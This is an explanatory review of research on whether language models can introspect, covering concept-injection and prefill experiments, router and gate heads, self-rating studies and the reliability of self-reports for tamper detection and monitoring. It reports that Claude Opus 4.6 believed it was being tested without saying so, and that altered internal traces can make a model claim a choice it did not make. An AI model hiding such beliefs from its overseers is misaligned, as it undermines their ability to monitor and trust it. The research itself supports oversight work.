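Users of some systems can write, or "prefill", part of a model's reply. Lindsey used prefilling to test whether models consult their earlier internal activity without being told to. The model read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually said it was an accident.

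Lindsey then injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity as it read the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the pattern for a different word, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, did not have this effect. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activity representing what it had been about to say.

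Such a check could help with the problem Ortega and colleagues identified, that a model needs to treat its own guesses differently from other people's statements. But the experiment also shows that someone can defeat the check by altering the trace, which led the model to report the word "bread" as its own when it had not chosen it.

In Opus 4.1, the disowning test worked best slightly over halfway through the network, and the detection test about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that models have several separate mechanisms for such tasks, so a model that passes one test may fail another.

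### What would count as introspection

Lindsey proposes four criteria for a report that shows introspection:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the state causes the report, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through the model's visible output. A model that notices its strange answers and infers that someone has tampered with it fails this criterion.
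- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and the report comes from that representation.

If a model calls itself a language model because it learned to do so, the statement is accurate but isn't grounded in the model's inspection of itself. The last criterion, that the model represents its own state, is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the pattern for "love". It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation makes that word likely. Answering whether it detects an unexpected thought requires a further step, since the pattern for "love" doesn't itself produce the answer "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have shown that the models represent their own states.

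Singh and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to credit models with introspection. They say a test must require privileged access, so that nobody can pass it using the input alone. The report must also come from a representation of the model's own processing, which is close to Lindsey's last criterion. They point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate, and the altered activity would cause them, but few people would call this introspection.

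Their privileged-access condition undermines a test devised by Ji-An and colleagues. Researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity as it reads them. They show the model some sentences with their group labels, then ask it to label new ones. In one version, a model could succeed without knowledge of its own activity, because the sentences were about right and wrong, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and it could guess the labels from their meaning. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

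In another version, which grouped the sentences by the main ways the model's activity varied, simple classifiers did as well as the model or better, even though they received only the numbers that represent the input words before the network processes them. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a test of whether a model could report which of two conflicting claims it believed more strongly, for example that the capital of France is Paris or that it is Rome. A classifier that saw only the two city names got 55% of Gemma 3 27B's labels for the true answer right, compared with 48% for the model itself. These results show that the models could have passed the tests without access to their internal states, but they don't prove that the models lacked that access.

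Similar doubts apply to evidence that models can control their internal activity. Lindsey found that Claude models copying an unrelated sentence represented aquariums more strongly when the prompt told them to think about aquariums than when it told them not to. But the prompt named the concept, and responding to that doesn't require privileged access. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed this clue. They had four open-weight models repeat one sentence 50 times and try to raise a score, without telling them that the score measured a feature of their internal activity, such as how positive it was. The models couldn't reliably control the score. In one set of sessions, activity became more positive whether the score rewarded positive activity, rewarded negative activity or was random.

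### Altered activity or just something odd?

Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition because the input contains no sign of the injection, but Singh and colleagues question what the model detects. In Lindsey's trials, the model's activity was either normal or altered, so a model could succeed by reporting that something was unusual, without recognising that anyone had changed its activity.

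Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B roughly reproduced Lindsey's result on the original task, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues also added trials in which they left the model's activity unaltered but gave it an odd prompt, which said that the model was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Both models often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the models could choose between an odd prompt, altered activity and neither, Llama tended to choose altered activity and did little better than chance, while Qwen usually chose neither.

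This is good evidence that the models don't recognise tampering as such, but weaker evidence against introspection in a broader sense. The text in an injection trial is ordinary, so a correct report that something is odd still has to depend on the altered activity. Similarly, a person can report feeling drowsy without knowing whether a pill or a dull lecture caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. However, they argue that successful detection doesn't show that the model represents its own states, since a simple response to anything unusual would produce the same answers.

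Other researchers have re-examined whether injections just make "yes" more likely. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) examines whether a general shift in a model's answers could explain apparent introspection in Llama 3.1 8B. *Introspection or entropy?* compares the probability of "yes" on the introspection question with its probability on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection. Measuring probabilities is more sensitive than Lindsey's method of counting answers. If an injection raised the probability of a wrong "yes" from one in a million to one in a thousand, counting answers over 50 trials would probably not reveal the increase.

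### How a change becomes a report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of the words or nowhere, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". A general tendency to report a change could lead a model to answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, but it wouldn't help it choose the right word here. The researchers scored only the first token of each answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

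| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, which gave very different results. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama reported a change in 87% of trials without one. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy would presumably be lower for concepts in general. Injecting random patterns of the same size brought accuracy below 10%, which shows that the models weren't just responding to the amount of change.

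The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are the parts of a network that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In each model, one or two "router heads" helped select which position the model reported. When the researchers made these heads attend to a different word, the models most often reported that word instead, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. A separate group of 32 "gate heads", about 3% to 4% of each model's heads, affected whether the model reported any change.

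When Zou and colleagues set the gate heads' activity to what it was in a trial without an injection, the models tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried information about the position. A model can therefore have information about a change in its activity and still deny detecting one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement, in which the model answers "no" by default unless evidence of an injection suppresses that answer.

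The circuit explains how altered activity can cause a correct report without passing through visible text. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly in this way is a form of introspection. Singh and colleagues would ask whether the gate heads represent a fact about the model's state or only respond to unusual activity, like the program with a threshold. The experiments don't answer this question, partly because researchers disagree about what such a representation would look like in a network.

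### Models that outsiders can't examine

The best results come from Claude models, and only Anthropic can inject patterns into them. Singh and colleagues therefore could not run their odd prompts alongside injections in Claude, so nobody has published a direct test of whether Opus 4.1 would confuse odd prompts with injections.

Attempts to find the ability in other models have given conflicting results. *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success with one of the largest open models and suggests that the difference comes from the later training Anthropic uses to give Claude its character as an assistant. Some evidence fits this explanation. Lindsey found that base models raised many false alarms and did no better overall than if they had ignored the injections. Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models answered as trained assistants.

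Singh and colleagues got a higher detection rate from the smaller Llama 3.1 70B than Lindsey got from Claude. They scored only which option the model chose, whereas Lindsey also required the model to name the concept. The ability seems more specific to Claude when the scoring is stricter. Looser measures, such as shifts in the probability of an answer, show signs of detection in open models that rarely report it in words.

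Naming the concept is also not a decisive test. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" on any subject, so a model could detect that something was odd and then name the right concept only because the injection had made that word more likely. When Lindsey injected random patterns, the model claimed to detect something in 9 of 100 trials, even at a high strength, and the words it named showed no discernible pattern.

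*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much could be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. Developers also train many assistants to deny having mental states, so a "no" may reflect that training. Lindsey had seen something similar in older Claude models, some of which performed better in versions trained not to refuse requests.

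Shiller's results don't show that Claude lacks the ability, since outsiders don't have access to the models most likely to have it. They do shift the burden of proof to researchers with access, who would have to show that the same alternative explanations fail for their own models. Opus 4 and 4.1 are older models, and their success rates are a poor guide to whether current models do better or worse.

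### Rating a state from 0 to 9

Injected concepts are artificial, and developers more often want to know about states that arise in ordinary use. A common method is to ask the model to rate its state on a numerical scale. Researchers have used such ratings to measure models' confidence and emotions, and Anthropic has used them in assessing its models' welfare.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared self-ratings with internal activity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes to score each model's activity for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. Each model then held 100 ten-turn conversations, and at every turn the researchers asked it to rate itself on these states from 0 to 9. They left the questions and ratings out of the conversation so that one rating couldn't affect the next.

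Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of their happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe scores for the same states fell. Where a rating did follow the probe score, the score before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for the score just after the question. Asking the question changed the activity the researchers wanted to measure. A question about the length of the model's last reply changed it just as much, so the effect doesn't depend on asking about feelings.

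When Martorell and Bianchi altered a model's activity along one of the probes' directions, its rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But they often followed the wrong state. A rating matched the probe for its own state better than the probes for the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Llama 3.1 8B's happiness rating, for example, had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and 0.10 with the one for happiness. Ratings also changed little when the question was about the user's state instead of the model's. Larger models did no better, though the study included none of the largest.

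Researchers can avoid the disturbance by reading the model's activity from outside before asking it anything. Breuer's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only says that an observer cannot fully measure a system containing itself. The probes are imperfect too, but Martorell and Bianchi found that altering activity along each probe's direction changed the tone of the model's replies, so imperfect probes probably don't fully explain the weak match with the ratings.

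### When to trust a self-report

Suppose a company asks its model in every conversation whether anyone has tampered with the model's internal activity, and one conversation in a hundred involves tampering. If the model detects 20% of cases, as the best Claude models did, it will catch 20 of the 100 cases in 10,000 conversations and miss 80. A "no" therefore lowers the chance of tampering only from 1% to about 0.8%.

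How much a "yes" can be trusted depends on the rate of false alarms. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, which would produce 297 false alarms in the other 9,900 conversations. Only 6% of the "yes" answers would then be right, compared with all of them if the true rate were zero. The company would need thousands of trials without tampering to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

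A report deserves more trust if the same internal processes produce both the report and the behaviour it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for this overlap in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. Like Plunkett and colleagues, they gave a model randomly chosen preferences by training it only on choices, here the choices Qwen3 32B made for 100 fictional characters.

The model learned to make the intended choices before it learned to report on them accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it was meant to learn, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model may therefore behave consistently but describe its behaviour badly.

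Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. They measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Comparing the contributions doesn't require anyone to read the reports, which would be useful where nobody can verify what a model says. So far this check has worked only on preferences that researchers put into the models, and the figures are group averages, so it may give the wrong result for a single model.

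*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models have a limited set of representations they can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning, while a much larger amount of their processing is automatic. If so, even a model that reported everything it could would leave out most of its processing.

Researchers can also translate a model's internal activity into words without asking the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that uses two copies of a language model. One describes internal activity in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information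 about the activity. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Training rewards the reconstruction, not the truth of each sentence, so a description could contain plausible details that have no basis in the activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic now bases monitors for deployed models on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

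A developer who wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested could record the model's internal activity during the task, translate that activity into text, and only then ask the model. Asking first could change the activity and might make the model suspect a test. If the translation mentions a test but the model denies suspecting one, the developer should look for further evidence before believing either.
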